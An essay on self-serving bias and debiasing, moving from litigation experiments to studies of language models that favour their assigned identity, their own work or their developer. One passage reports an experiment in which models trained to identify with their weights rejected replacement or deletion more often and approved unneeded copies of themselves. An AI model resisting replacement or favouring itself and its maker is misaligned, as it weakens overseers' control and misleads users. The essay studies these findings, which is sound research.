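Warnings also fail against biases that have little to do with self-interest. Hindsight bias is the tendency to exaggerate how predictable an outcome was once one knows it. Similarly, Fischhoff (1977) found that people who saw a general-knowledge question together with its answer overestimated how likely they would have been to know the answer. Telling people about the bias didn't help, and neither did advising them to work harder. The essay *Hindsight bias* describes a similar failure in a case about flood damage. Of the people who knew that the flood had happened, 57 percent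 found that failing to take precautions had been negligent. In another group, who also knew about the flood but whom the experimenters had told to avoid hindsight bias, 56 percent found the same. These people had no stake in the case, so wounded pride can't be the only reason that people ignore warnings.

Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested a milder warning on law students. The students took part in a mock Supreme Court hearing of an insider-trading case, *U.S. v. Newman*. In each group of three, one student argued for the government, one argued for the defendant and one sat as a justice. The roles were assigned randomly or nearly so. Afterwards, the students predicted anonymously which side would win. About 50 percent of those who had argued for the government predicted a government win, compared with 20 percent of those who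 had argued for the defendant. Most of the students had known their role for no more than 40 minutes.

In the last two semesters, half of the students saw a message before they made their prediction. It reminded the advocates that they were no longer in that role and should answer as neutral observers. The role effect was 26 percentage points among students who saw the message, compared with 31 points among those who had received their roles in class but saw no message. Only 51 advocates saw it, so the comparison is too imprecise to rule out that the message removed the whole role effect or made it considerably larger.

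The message seems to have changed the students' answers. In those two semesters, 42 percent of the students who saw it predicted a win for the government, compared with 24 percent of those who didn't. Spamann suggests that the call for neutrality pushed predictions towards an even split. If so, the advocates on both sides may have moved in the same direction by about the same amount, which would leave the role effect as large as before. A student who is asked to be neutral can give a more neutral-sounding answer and still be influenced by her role.

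### What a person needs to correct a bias

Wilson and Brekke (1994) offer an explanation for why warnings fail. To correct a biased judgment, a person has to notice the bias, want to remove it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust her judgment. A warning can fail at any of these points.

The warned disputants failed at the beginning because they didn't think the warning applied to them. Greater effort doesn't solve this problem. Wegener and Petty, who developed a similar account of correction, point out that even people who are thinking hard may be unaware of what is biasing them. Incentives don't necessarily help either. In the experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, affiliation with an interested party affected people's judgments even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments matched their public ones, which suggests they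 believed what they said.

With hindsight bias, someone can accept that she is biased and still be unable to adjust. A juror may know that hearing about a flood has affected her judgment, but to correct for it she has to imagine how likely a flood would have seemed if she had never heard about this one.

In a lawsuit, the direction of the bias is easy to guess once a person admits that she may have one. Its size is much harder. If she tries to correct her judgment by subtraction, the result is

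**corrected judgment = unbiased judgment + actual bias − estimated bias**

Take the plaintiff who predicts $40,000 but would have predicted $30,000 without a stake. Her corrected figure depends on how large she thinks her bias is:

| Bias she subtracts | Corrected prediction | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $40,000 | $10,000 too high |
| $10,000 | $30,000 | none |
| $18,000 | $22,000 | $8,000 too low |

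If she had no bias to begin with, any correction would introduce one.

Warnings about bias have had mixed results. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes Wilson and Brekke's survey of studies in which researchers warned people about potentially biasing information or drew their attention to it. The bias disappeared in some studies, but in others people corrected too little, too much or not at all.

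The best-known cases of overcorrection involve priming, in which an earlier task brings an idea to mind and so affects a later judgment. People who have just been thinking about kindness, for example, typically rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) primed people with personality traits in what seemed to be an unrelated task, then reminded half of them of that task before they made their judgments. Those who weren't reminded judged in line with the primed trait, while those who were reminded judged in the opposite direction. Remembering where the idea came from seems to have led them to discount it too heavily.

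In Wegener and Petty's account, people correct their judgments according to their own theory of how a factor has affected them, and that theory may be wrong. Someone who believes that thinking about kindness has greatly inflated her opinion of a stranger will lower that opinion a lot, even if the effect was slight.

According to Econlib, economists would probably be more inclined than psychologists to treat a mixture of undercorrection and overcorrection as evidence of rationality. That view has merit if people's corrections are right on average and err randomly in both directions, because their judgments then have no systematic bias. But the mixture in Wilson and Brekke's survey comes from different studies. If people consistently correct too much for one influence and too little for another, their errors are still systematic.

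Even a correction that is right on average can make individual judgments worse. Spamann notes that his role effect of 30 points is consistent with 70 percent of the students being unbiased. If seven of ten plaintiffs are unbiased and the other three each predict $20,000 too much, the average bias is $6,000. Suppose a researcher tells them this and all ten subtract $6,000. Their average prediction is then exactly right, and measuring the role effect would reveal no bias on their side. But the seven who were right are now $6,000 too low, and the other three are still $14,000 too high. The average size of the errors has risen from $6,000 to $8,400.

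A plaintiff who wants to correct her judgment needs to know about her own bias, which she can't learn from a statistic about plaintiffs in general.

### Considering the opposite

Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) build on Fischhoff's 1982 distinction between attributing a bias to the person and attributing it to the task. A warning is meant to change the person and leaves the task as it was. The alternative is to change the task so that the person comes across considerations she would otherwise miss, without first having to admit that she is biased.

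In *Considering the opposite*, Lord and colleagues compared the two approaches using mixed evidence on capital punishment, like that used in the 1979 experiment. They asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They asked others to consider at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The second instruction reduced the bias more. It also worked better in another experiment on how people test their first impressions of someone's personality.

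A student told to be unbiased can sincerely reply that she already is. It is harder for her to say whether a study she has just called careless would still look seriously flawed if it supported her side. To answer, she has to imagine the opposite result and judge the flaw again, which gives her at least a rough version of the comparison that introspection can't provide.

If participants had reported less bias just to please the experimenters, the instruction to be fair and unbiased should have worked better, because it made the experimenters' wishes more obvious.

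Lord and colleagues also gave participants material that made the opposite possibility more prominent, without telling them to consider it, and this too reduced the bias. So people may not need to follow a mental rule if they encounter the other possibility in a form they can't easily skip.

Writing down reasons against one's answer can have a similar effect. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer two-choice general-knowledge questions and state the probability that their choice was correct. People tend to be overconfident on such tasks. Those who wrote down reasons for and against both answers gave probabilities that better matched how often they were right. In a second experiment, people listed a reason after choosing an answer. Listing a reason against the answer helped, but listing one for it did not, so the benefit didn't come simply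 from spending longer on the question.

The same approach reduces hindsight bias, which warnings had failed to do. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) told people the results of scientific studies and asked them to explain how the studies could have turned out differently. This made the actual results seem less inevitable, though it did not remove the bias completely. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that the approach can also help experts, who were less influenced by an arbitrary starting figure if they first listed arguments against it.

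These tasks probably correct different errors. Listing reasons against a conclusion helps someone who has not looked for them or has forgotten them. It may do less for someone who knows the reasons but judges them more strictly than the reasons on her own side. Asking whether she would accept the same method if it had produced the opposite result addresses that problem more directly.

The effect also depends on finding good objections. A person who can think of only weak ones may become more confident. Most participants in these experiments had nothing to gain from their answers, so the results don't show that the method works for someone with a stake in the conclusion.

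### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

In a 1997 experiment, Babcock and colleagues had 23 of 49 pairs of students list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting the award. The students had a stake in the result because their settlements counted towards their grade in a negotiation class.

| | No list (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs who settled | 65% | 96% |
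| Average gap between predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average bargaining periods before settling | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

(A pair that never settled counts as seven periods.)

Nine of the 26 pairs without a list failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs with a list. The average gap between the predictions within a pair was $17,107 smaller with a list, though the standard errors that Babcock and colleagues report give a plausible range of roughly $3,000 to $31,000 for this reduction. Chance could explain the remaining gap, but the data are also compatible with a role effect of $15,000, so the bias may not have disappeared.

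Listing weaknesses may also have helped in ways other than bringing the predictions closer together. Among pairs who made no list, those whose predictions were further apart took longer to settle, but there was no such relationship among pairs who made one. Babcock and colleagues suggest that the task both reduced disagreement about the judge's award and made the remaining disagreement matter less. For example, a plaintiff who has just written that the motorcyclist was careless may still predict $40,000, but feel less sure of it and accept $30,000 to avoid the risk. Another possible explanation is that the pairs with lists settled so quickly that their settlement times varied too little to show a relationship.

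The instruction to list weaknesses came with a warning, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. The students read that disputants often don't think carefully about the weaknesses in their case and are then surprised by the ruling. They also read that plaintiffs often receive less than they expect and defendants often have to pay more. A third group that read the warning but made no list would have shown how much the warning contributed. The earlier disputants heard about the bias and didn't change, which suggests that the warning alone would have achieved little. But they took part in a different experiment and may not have received such specific information.

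Participants may also pick up cues about how the experimenter expects them to behave. Babcock and colleagues concede that students who thought litigants were supposed to be biased might have acted that way when nobody told them otherwise. The opposite could have happened in the other group, where the instructions said that disputants' expectations tend to be wrong. A student who wanted to please the experimenter could lower her prediction without changing her mind, but she would be less likely to accept a worse settlement when her grade depended on it. The higher settlement rate is therefore harder to dismiss than the smaller gap between predictions.

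Asking people to write an essay about the other side's point of view seems to have helped less. Loewenstein and his collaborators tried this, and it didn't work, according to Scientific American. (Listing holes in one's own case "helped a bit", according to the same article, which is a more modest effect than the 1997 results suggest.) This may be because people can write an opponent's argument without believing it. A plaintiff can explain that the defendant blames the motorcyclist's speed, while privately dismissing this as what any defendant would say. But if she lists the speed as a weakness in her own case, she has to accept that it could cost her money.

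Babcock and colleagues think courts could use the method cheaply. American federal judges can already order the parties to attend a settlement conference, and could ask each side to list the weaknesses in its case there. In the experiment, nobody showed the lists to the other side or the judge, so the students had no tactical reason to leave anything out. Real litigants would need to be assured that their lists would also stay private. They may also need more than one attempt, because a lawyer who has spent two years on a case has had time to prepare an answer to every weakness she lists.

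### Choosing the standard before the stake

Self-serving judgments of fairness depend on having more than one defensible standard to choose from. Agreeing on a standard in advance removes that choice. Suppose two colleagues are about to start a job and don't know which of them will work longer. If they agree now to split the pay in proportion to hours worked, the one who works less can't later switch to equal pay as the fairer standard.

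The experiments on timing support this indirectly. People who read the accident file before they learned their role bargained more successfully, and advisors who evaluated two investments before hearing about their commission gave less biased advice. Both are examples of blinding, which means withholding information that could bias a judge. If the judge will eventually learn what she stands to gain, fixing the criteria in advance is useful because she chooses them before she knows.

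A rule for settling a dispute works much better if both sides agree on it before they know whom it favours. A teachers' union and a school board could agree to compare salaries only with districts of similar size within 30 miles. But if both sides already know what those districts pay, each can work out which rule would favour it, and they end up arguing about the distance instead of the salaries. Vague criteria are also weak, because people can agree on them in advance and still interpret them to suit themselves. An employer who promises to reward "commitment", for example, can decide later what counts as commitment.

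Breaking a judgment into parts also leaves less room for interpretation. Spamann describes an experiment by Schweizer (2018) that eliminated the role effect by asking participants to estimate each probability in a calculation separately, then showing them the result.

The calculation can use the odds from earlier in the report. Suppose a plaintiff feels about 80 percent sure that a driver was speeding. Before considering any evidence, she puts the odds at 1 to 1. She thinks the skid marks are three times as likely if he was speeding, and a passenger's testimony is twice as likely if he was not. Her own figures give odds of 1 × 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, or a probability of 60 percent. She now has to explain the difference. She may decide that one of her estimates was wrong, but she can no longer rely on a general impression alone.

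This method has limits too. If she slightly exaggerates the strength of every favourable item, the errors multiply, and the calculation may make a biased conclusion look precise. Schweizer's participants were also not lawyers, and the questions were not about law. Spamann adds that Simon (2004) had found that weighing arguments reduced bias, but that law students still showed a role effect even though they are trained to weigh arguments all the time.

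### Letting someone else decide

Loewenstein has also suggested making use of the bias, according to Scientific American. Each side in a dispute may be so sure of its case that it can't imagine a neutral person disagreeing, so both should be happy to let a third party decide. If the third party charges less than a trial would cost, they can save money without becoming less biased, although at least one side will probably be disappointed.

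Arbitration helps only if it replaces a trial. Babcock and colleagues describe studies of compulsory arbitration for car accident claims in New Jersey, which found that most of the arbitrated cases would otherwise have settled. The programme had no appreciable effect on settlement rates or the cost of litigation. The confidence that makes people willing to accept an arbitrator may also keep them from settling beforehand.

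### Training with feedback

More thorough teaching might work better than a brief warning. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) gave participants one training session, either a computer game or an instructional video. The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits what one already thinks) and the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character while overlooking their circumstances. The second covered anchoring, judging probability by resemblance, and assuming that other people think as one does.

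The games reduced bias by at least 32 percent immediately afterwards, and by at least 24 percent in a follow-up test two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 19 percent both times. People also improved on problems set in other contexts, including kinds of problem the training hadn't covered. This is a good result for one session, although most of the bias remained in some comparisons.

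The games let players practise and gave them feedback on their own answers, which may explain why they worked better. A player who has just made a biased choice learns that it was biased, so she no longer has to decide whether a statement about people in general applies to her. She also gets some idea of how far off she was and a chance to try again.

Litigants and advisors rarely get such feedback. A game designer knows which answers are biased, but a plaintiff who wins less than she predicted can't tell whether she was biased or the judge was harsh. The game also covered six biases that did not include self-serving bias, and its players had nothing to gain from the biased answers.

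Ordinary teaching has a weaker record than these games. In *Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing*, Kenyon and Beaulac (2014) argue that empirical evidence casts doubt on a common, intuitive approach to teaching students to overcome biases in critical thinking courses, and they propose a broader range of strategies. Students who can define biases in an exam may be no better at noticing their own than the disputants who read about self-serving bias.

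### When awareness does help

Some studies have found that awareness helps. In *Can you trust your lawyer's call?* (Jeklic, 2023), 166 participants advised one side or the other in a legal dispute. The claimants' advisers expected the judge to award 69 percent more than the defendants' advisers did. Both groups found the arguments for their own side about 30 percent more convincing than those for the other. Alerting them to the bias reduced it, as did asking them to take the other side's perspective.

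Jeklic also tried dialectical bootstrapping, in which a person makes an estimate, assumes it is wrong, makes a second estimate on that basis and averages the two. A plaintiff's adviser who first predicts $40,000 and then $28,000 would end with $34,000. If the unbiased figure is $30,000, her error falls from $10,000 to $4,000. Averaging usually leaves some of the bias in place. Even if her second estimate were exactly right, the average would be $5,000 too high.

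None of the methods Jeklic tried eliminated the bias, and many of the advisers showed signs of naive realism and a bias blind spot. Still, the result counts against the claim that warnings never work. The advisers were judging a client's case rather than their own, which may have made it easier to accept that their view was one-sided. It would also be surprising if every warning had exactly no effect, and Spamann's data can't rule out a reduction as large as a law professor might hope for.

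Research on prejudice also offers lawyers and mediators more encouraging advice. *Follow the Science* (Hoffman and Winter, 2022) surveys techniques for reducing unconscious bias and includes awareness among seven promising kinds of intervention. How people learn about their bias seems to matter. Vitriol and Moskowitz (2021) note that learning that one's actions are biased is threatening, and that people often respond defensively. In four experiments with more than 2,500 participants, they found that people became less defensive and more aware of their bias if they felt less to blame for it and more able to control it. Some of the increase in awareness remained about six months later. However, awareness is only the first step in correcting a bias, and people who admit to one may still misjudge its size.

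A warning seems more likely to change a judgment if it names a specific influence that the person can recognise. When Strack and colleagues reminded participants of the priming task, the participants knew exactly what might have affected them, and they had no reason to protect the impression it had left. They adjusted their judgments, but too much. A litigant who gets a general warning about self-interest has neither advantage. She has to work out where her role has affected her opinions about the injuries, the witnesses and the law, and each opinion looks to her like a fact about the case.

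A plaintiff also has a reason to keep her bias, because losing it means accepting that her claim may be worth $10,000 less than she thought. Someone who wants to treat job applicants equally, by contrast, would usually be glad to lose a prejudice she didn't know she had.

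## Whether language models show self-serving bias

A plaintiff who loses her bias may also lose $10,000 that she was counting on. A language model that reads the accident file for her gains nothing if she wins, so it isn't obvious what a self-serving bias in a model would serve. Someone who says that models have this bias may be making any of three claims:

- Models imitate the way people favour themselves in writing.
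- Models favour whatever the prompt says they are.
- Models have interests of their own, and their judgments serve those interests.

If a model favours whichever side it speaks for, even in disputes that have nothing to do with AI, that would be evidence that it is imitating bias in its training text. An experimenter could test this by measuring how much the model's judgments in the accident case change with the side it is assigned. For a stronger test, developers could train a second model on less one-sided text and check whether the effect shrinks.

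An experimenter can show that a model favours its assigned identity by changing only the line that names the model and checking whether its favourable judgments move to the new name. It is much harder to show that a model has interests. The model would have to keep favouring the same thing after its name changed, do so in several kinds of task, and give something up for it, such as a better result on the task at hand. The experimenter would also have to rule out the possibility that the model favours that thing only because its training text described it favourably.

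More than one of these claims can be true, and a model that prefers the identity it was assigned might only be imitating how people write about themselves. Strictly speaking, only a model with interests could be self-serving, because the bias has to benefit whoever is judging. But imitation alone could mislead a user just as badly.

### Human text and assistant training

Self-serving bias can enter a model at several points. The human text it learns from is full of people arguing in their own favour. Assistant training may add a slant if raters prefer slanted answers, or if the developer chooses examples and rules that protect the developer's reputation. A system prompt may also give the model an identity to favour. Most experiments test a finished product, in which these sources are mixed together.

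Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effect of a model's pretraining from that of its later training as an assistant. They trained two small models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two collections of assistant examples, running each combination three times with different random settings. They then scored the resulting assistants on 32 biases. Each score compared a model's average answers to two versions of a question, only one of which contained something that might bias the answer, such as an irrelevant number.

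Models that started as the same text predictor had more similar bias scores than models given assistant training on the same collection. On a measure of how well a grouping fits, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by original model scored 0.104, grouping by training collection scored 0.028, and random groupings averaged 0.014. The original model therefore mattered more than the assistant training, although 0.104 is still a loose fit.

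An earlier paper by Itzhak and others, *Instructed to Bias* (2023), seems to suggest the opposite. It found little or no bias in text predictors and pronounced biases after assistant training. The two results are compatible if the original model determines which biases it is prone to and assistant training brings them out. Belief bias, for example, is the tendency to let a conclusion's believability affect whether one thinks an argument is valid. On one test of it, both original models scored close to zero. After their usual assistant training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the training collections, most versions of each model kept the same direction of bias.

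OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in training text, so the text may not explain the whole difference between them. Both models are also small and old by current standards. The analysis concerns the overall pattern of 32 biases, so self-serving bias in particular could have a different origin.

Human text is unlikely to fully explain a model's preference for itself. A model can learn the habit of speaking well of oneself from human text, but it has to learn what counts as itself from something else.

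### A preference that follows the name

Lehr and colleagues gave models 16 words, such as "love", "peace", "failure" and "war", and asked them to write one of two names after each, for instance GPT or Gemini. A model with no preference would pair its own name with a good word, or its rival's with a bad one, about half the time. The public web versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 87 to 98 percent of the words.

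GPT-4o's preference disappeared when the researchers used the programming interface, where no system prompt named the model. They then added a line that identified it either correctly or as its rival, and did the same with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table gives the share of words on which each model favoured its real name:

| | No identity given | Real identity | Rival's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, against Gemini | 53% | 94% | 0.2% |
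| GPT-4o, against Claude | 51% | 91% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against Claude | | 90% | 12% |

Giving a model a false identity reversed its preference in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, it left Gemini with almost no preference. The models also favoured "Kingo", an invented model, when told they were Kingo. A prompt that said "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce a preference for ChatGPT, so mentioning a name was not enough. Lehr and colleagues found a similar pattern in models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, though a false identity sometimes only weakened the preference.

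The preference extended to companies and, less strongly, to their chief executives. GPT-4o favoured Google's Sundar Pichai over OpenAI's Sam Altman under every assigned identity, but less strongly when it was assigned the identity of ChatGPT. Both the assigned identity and what the model has learned about a person's reputation seem to affect its preference, sometimes in opposite directions.

Pairing words has no right answer, however, and the models had to pair the bad words with something. Lehr and colleagues therefore also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for advice on three decisions. The models rated a job candidate who had praised one AI model and dismissed another, a security product built on one of the models, and the safety of a medical chatbot. The researchers varied which AI model the candidate had praised or the product used.

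The models gave reliably higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests. The differences were mostly less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but the ratings varied so little that even small differences stood out. Lehr and colleagues calculated that a randomly chosen rating of the matching option would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the other option 65.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no preference. Telling the models to be neutral barely changed this figure.

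These ratings can also help to separate loyalty to an assigned identity from loyalty to a real one. Let *m* be how much a model favours the option linked to its real name whatever the prompt says, and let *i* be how much it favours the option linked to the name in the prompt. Then

**real option's lead under the real identity = m + i**

**real option's lead under the rival's identity = m − i**

When the prompt said it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated a medical chatbot built on GPT 0.15 points safer than one built on Gemini. When the prompt said it was Gemini, it rated the GPT chatbot 0.55 points less safe. Half the difference between these two results, *i*, is 0.35, and their average, *m*, is −0.20. Averaged over all 12 pairs of tests, *i* is about 0.15 and *m* about −0.07. The models therefore favoured the identity in the prompt and on average showed no preference for their real one. This counts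 against a fixed interest in the success of the real model but doesn't rule it out, because *m* also includes the model's opinion of the products. A model with such an interest could have the same *m* if it had a low opinion of its own product.

The hiring result may also have an explanation other than self-serving bias. An executive who consults ChatGPT probably works at a company that uses it, where a marketing manager who dismisses ChatGPT might fit in less well. But this doesn't explain why a model would rate a hospital's chatbot as safer when the model itself is given a different name, and GPT-4o's largest shift came in the chatbot test.

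Lehr and colleagues argue that the models were not just playing a role, because the models paired words such as "me" with good words even when they had no assigned identity. This suggests a general association between "me" and "good", which the name in the prompt then directs at a particular model. But a model could well learn this association from people's writing about themselves, so imitation explains the result at least as well as anything deeper does.

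### What newer models do

Developers have since replaced the models in these experiments, and much of the research on newer ones tests whether a model scores its own work higher than other work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng define self-preference as a model scoring its own text above other text that human readers consider equally good.

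Self-serving bias is hard to measure in language models because a model may rate its own answers highly for several reasons. The answers may be good, the model may favor its own writing style, or it may be unable to identify the better answer. Suppose a model has answered a hard question wrongly and must now choose between its answer and a correct one. If it can't identify the correct one, it will pick its own wrong answer about half the time, but it would pick another model's wrong answer just as often.

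Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having models choose sentences instead of writing them. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, each chose 20 sentences from a list of 200 as ingredients for a story. Each model did this 30 times, and all ten then rated the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.

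GPT-5.5 rated its own selections 0.86 points higher than other models' selections, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. Most of this difference reflected quality, since models that rated their own selections highly also tended to receive high ratings from other judges. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for quality and for how strict each judge was, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same rating, models favored their own selections by an average of 0.003 points. With those two judges included, the average was 0.18 points, but the researchers also found no reliable effect in an analysis that allowed the preference to differ between judges.

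The preference reappeared when Chae and colleagues added labels. They chose pairs of selections that a judge had rated about equally, then described each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The average rating was about 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, regardless of who had made the selection. All ten judges gave higher ratings to work labelled as their own. The labels named no model, so a brand's reputation can't explain the difference. The bias towards a label therefore persists in models newer than GPT-4o, even though these models showed no reliable preference for their own work when they judged it blind.

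Other results suggest that the bias varies a good deal between models. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe Anthropic's software for generating tests of model behaviour. One test offers a model several options of similar quality, attributes one of them to the model itself, and asks it to choose the best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias of four Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4 showed less when it could reason for longer before answering, mainly because it more often declined to judge its own option. That is a sensible thing for a judge with a conflict of interest to do, but it doesn't show that the model would have judged fairly. (Anthropic makes the Claude models as well as the test, and another Claude model scored the answers.)

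Some models even appear to underrate their own work. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models explain the payment risks of different kinds of merchant, then score their own and one another's explanations out of 10. They compared the score each model gave itself with the average it received from the other four. GPT-5.1 scored itself 0.33 points lower than the others did, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 0.31 points lower, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored themselves 0.77 and 0.71 points higher. Hiding the models' names shrank these differences by about a quarter on average but reversed none of them.

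Wang and colleagues also asked 26 people from the payments industry to score the same explanations. The models' scores were 0.46 points higher than theirs on average, and GPT-5.1 and Claude came closest to the human scores. These two models may therefore have seemed harsh only because the others were too generous. The comparison also can't by itself show whether a model is modest about its own work or strict about all work, because a strict judge gives itself low scores too.

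### Bad news about the developer

A model's preference for its own name matters less to most users than a preference for its developer. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models are more lenient toward their own developers. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and used 25 question templates to ask 21 models, three from each company, about them. The questions included whether the story was accurate, how it reflected on the company, and whether the user should boycott it. Other models scored how openly and critically each answer dealt with the story, without being told which model had written it.

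A simple average would be misleading, because some companies are the subject of worse stories than others. Suppose a company's models score 3.0 on a 1-to-5 favourability scale for stories about their own company and 3.2 for stories about others. They look slightly harder on their own company. But if other companies' models score 2.5 on the first set and 3.2 on the second, the company's own models are half a point more favourable than expected. Finke and Casper adjust for this and for differences between models, judges and questions.

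The result is a partiality score from −1 to 1. A score of 1 would mean a model was as favourable as possible about its own company and as unfavourable as possible about all the others. Half a point in the example becomes 0.125 because it is divided by four, the distance between the ends of the five-point scale.

| Company | Partiality | Newest model | Other two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.130 | 0.130 and 0.183 |
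| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.065 and 0.133 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.047 and 0.057 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.032 and 0.047 |

xAI's partiality amounts to about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, and OpenAI's to about 0.14. Finke and Casper found no reliable partiality at Google, Meta or Alibaba. They had registered this comparison of companies in advance, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for the four positive results. A user would still struggle to notice an effect of this size in a single conversation. The estimates for DeepSeek and Alibaba rest on relatively few stories about those companies.

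At each of the four companies whose models were partial, the newest model was the least partial. If the order were random, this would happen about once in 81 times. The decline is encouraging but uncertain, because Finke and Casper examined individual models only after seeing the main results, and the newest models from xAI and OpenAI were practically tied with another model from the same company. Newer models may also be better at recognising a test and behave differently when they do.

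Finke and Casper leave open three explanations for the partiality, which could all be true. A company may have deliberately trained its models to protect its reputation. Training may also have had this effect by accident, for instance because it included employees' writing, which probably speaks well of the company. Or a model may have developed the goal by itself, because protecting its developer helps to preserve or promote the model. Only the last explanation would mean the model has interests of its own.

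The companies' publications do not settle the matter. In its guidelines for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be cautious about its own actions that could harm the company's reputation, which might encourage partiality toward the company. But Anthropic also says it doesn't want Claude to privilege the company's interests when deciding how to help users.

The experiments on identity don't settle it either. GPT-4o was slightly partial to OpenAI (0.032), even though none of the 25 questions identified OpenAI as its developer. In the word-pairing task, it had shown no preference for its own name when the prompt gave it no identity. Perhaps its training had made it favor OpenAI without giving it a stable sense of being an OpenAI model. Repeating the experiment with a prompt that identifies each model as a rival's would show whether the partiality follows the stated identity or stays with the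 real developer because of training.

In some answers, the models seemed to judge unwelcome evidence more strictly, as people do. A keyword search suggested that 22 percent of Anthropic's models' answers about Anthropic expressed doubt that the story was real, compared with 9 percent of their answers about other companies. Without the same figures for other companies' models, we can't tell whether the stories about Anthropic simply sounded less plausible. Adjusting for whether a story appeared after a model's training data ended hardly changed the main results.

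### Teaching a model what "I" refers to

If changing a model's name in a prompt can redirect its preferences, further training might redirect them more thoroughly. Hao and Ho tested this on five openly available models in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (2026). They trained separate versions of each model to say that "I" refers to one of five things: its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it), the process now running, its model family, its goal or its preferences.

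Each version learned from 1,200 questions and answers about identity. In one set of answers, for example, the model is its weights and ends when no copy of them exists. Hao and Ho removed anything that expressed a wish, a value judgment or an intention. They then presented scenarios in which a maintainer proposed, for instance, to replace the weights and delete every copy of the old ones, with no effect on the quality of the work.

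Models that had learned to identify with their weights rejected a change that would end those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Rejections of a change that would end what the model identified with also rose by 52 points for the running process, 27 for the model family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. Rejections fell in 14 of the 20 cases where the change would end something else, so the models had not become more resistant to change in general.

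The versions trained to identify with their weights were also more willing to be replaced by an exact copy, agreeing 74 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the original models. They were less willing to be replaced by an unrelated model, agreeing 18 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the originals. This makes sense if the weights are what matters, because only the exact copy keeps them.

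Only part of the increase in approval for extra copies reflects a stronger preference for the model itself. Approval for an unneeded copy of the model itself rose from 15 percent in the original models to 53 percent in this version. But approval for copying an unrelated model also rose, from zero to 29 percent, so the preference for copying itself grew only from 15 to 24 percentage points. Hao and Ho also report that models with control over a successor tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

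Nothing in the new training described ending as bad, so the models must have learned that elsewhere. Human text is an obvious candidate, because people who write about their own end usually want to avoid it. A model that has learned from the new training to describe the deletion of its weights as its end may respond to deletion as a person in a story would respond to death.

The experiment doesn't show self-serving bias in the sense used for litigants, because the models chose whether to approve a proposal and did not judge a question of fact or fairness. An experimenter could test for that bias by asking the same models whether a replacement would work as well as the original, and checking whether their answers depended on what they had learned to call "I".

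### Whether a model has anything to serve

Neuman makes the opposing case in *Justice After Identity* (2026). People disagree about taxes partly because some are rich and others are poor. A language model has no inherited wealth, social class or family, and loses nothing material when taxes rise. Neuman compares the model with the people in the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment who must choose the principles of a society without knowing their own place in it. Real people can't forget who they are. A model has no single human life to forget, and it has learned from many people's points of view, which Neuman suggests it might combine into a "view from everywhere".

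The argument is somewhat persuasive when the dispute is between people and nobody has given the model a side. A model that decides how to split pay between someone who worked seven hours and someone who worked ten will not receive either share. It can still be unfair, for example because one group wrote more of its training text, but that would not be self-serving bias.

A model with nothing at stake can still show the other kinds of bias. Lehr and colleagues list similar reasons to expect no self-preference, including that models have no feelings and no evolutionary need to survive, but they report a large self-preference. A model can imitate a bias just because its training text contains the pattern, and the labels in Chae and colleagues' experiment changed the ratings even though no model stood to gain from them. A user can also give a model a side by asking it to argue her case, and sycophancy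 may lead it to favour her even if she doesn't ask.

Neuman concedes that a model with no personal interest may still reflect institutional interests built into it. For example, when a model plays down a scandal at the company that made it, the company benefits whether or not the model does. Such a model resembles an employee who has absorbed her employer's views and no longer notices them, although the employee also has a salary to protect.

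None of these experiments made a model lose anything by favouring itself or its developer. The ratings and pairings had no consequences for the model, and Hao and Ho designed their scenarios so that refusing a change would not affect its work. A person who turns down a good settlement pays legal fees as a result, which is part of why we think she believes her own figure. Without a comparable test for models, the evidence that they are imitating or favouring an assigned identity is much stronger than the evidence that they are acting on interests.

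## Telling a language model to be impartial

A plaintiff who hears about self-serving bias tends to think the warning applies to the defendant. A language model might respond better than a person to a request for impartiality, because it has no stake in the damages and is trained to follow instructions.

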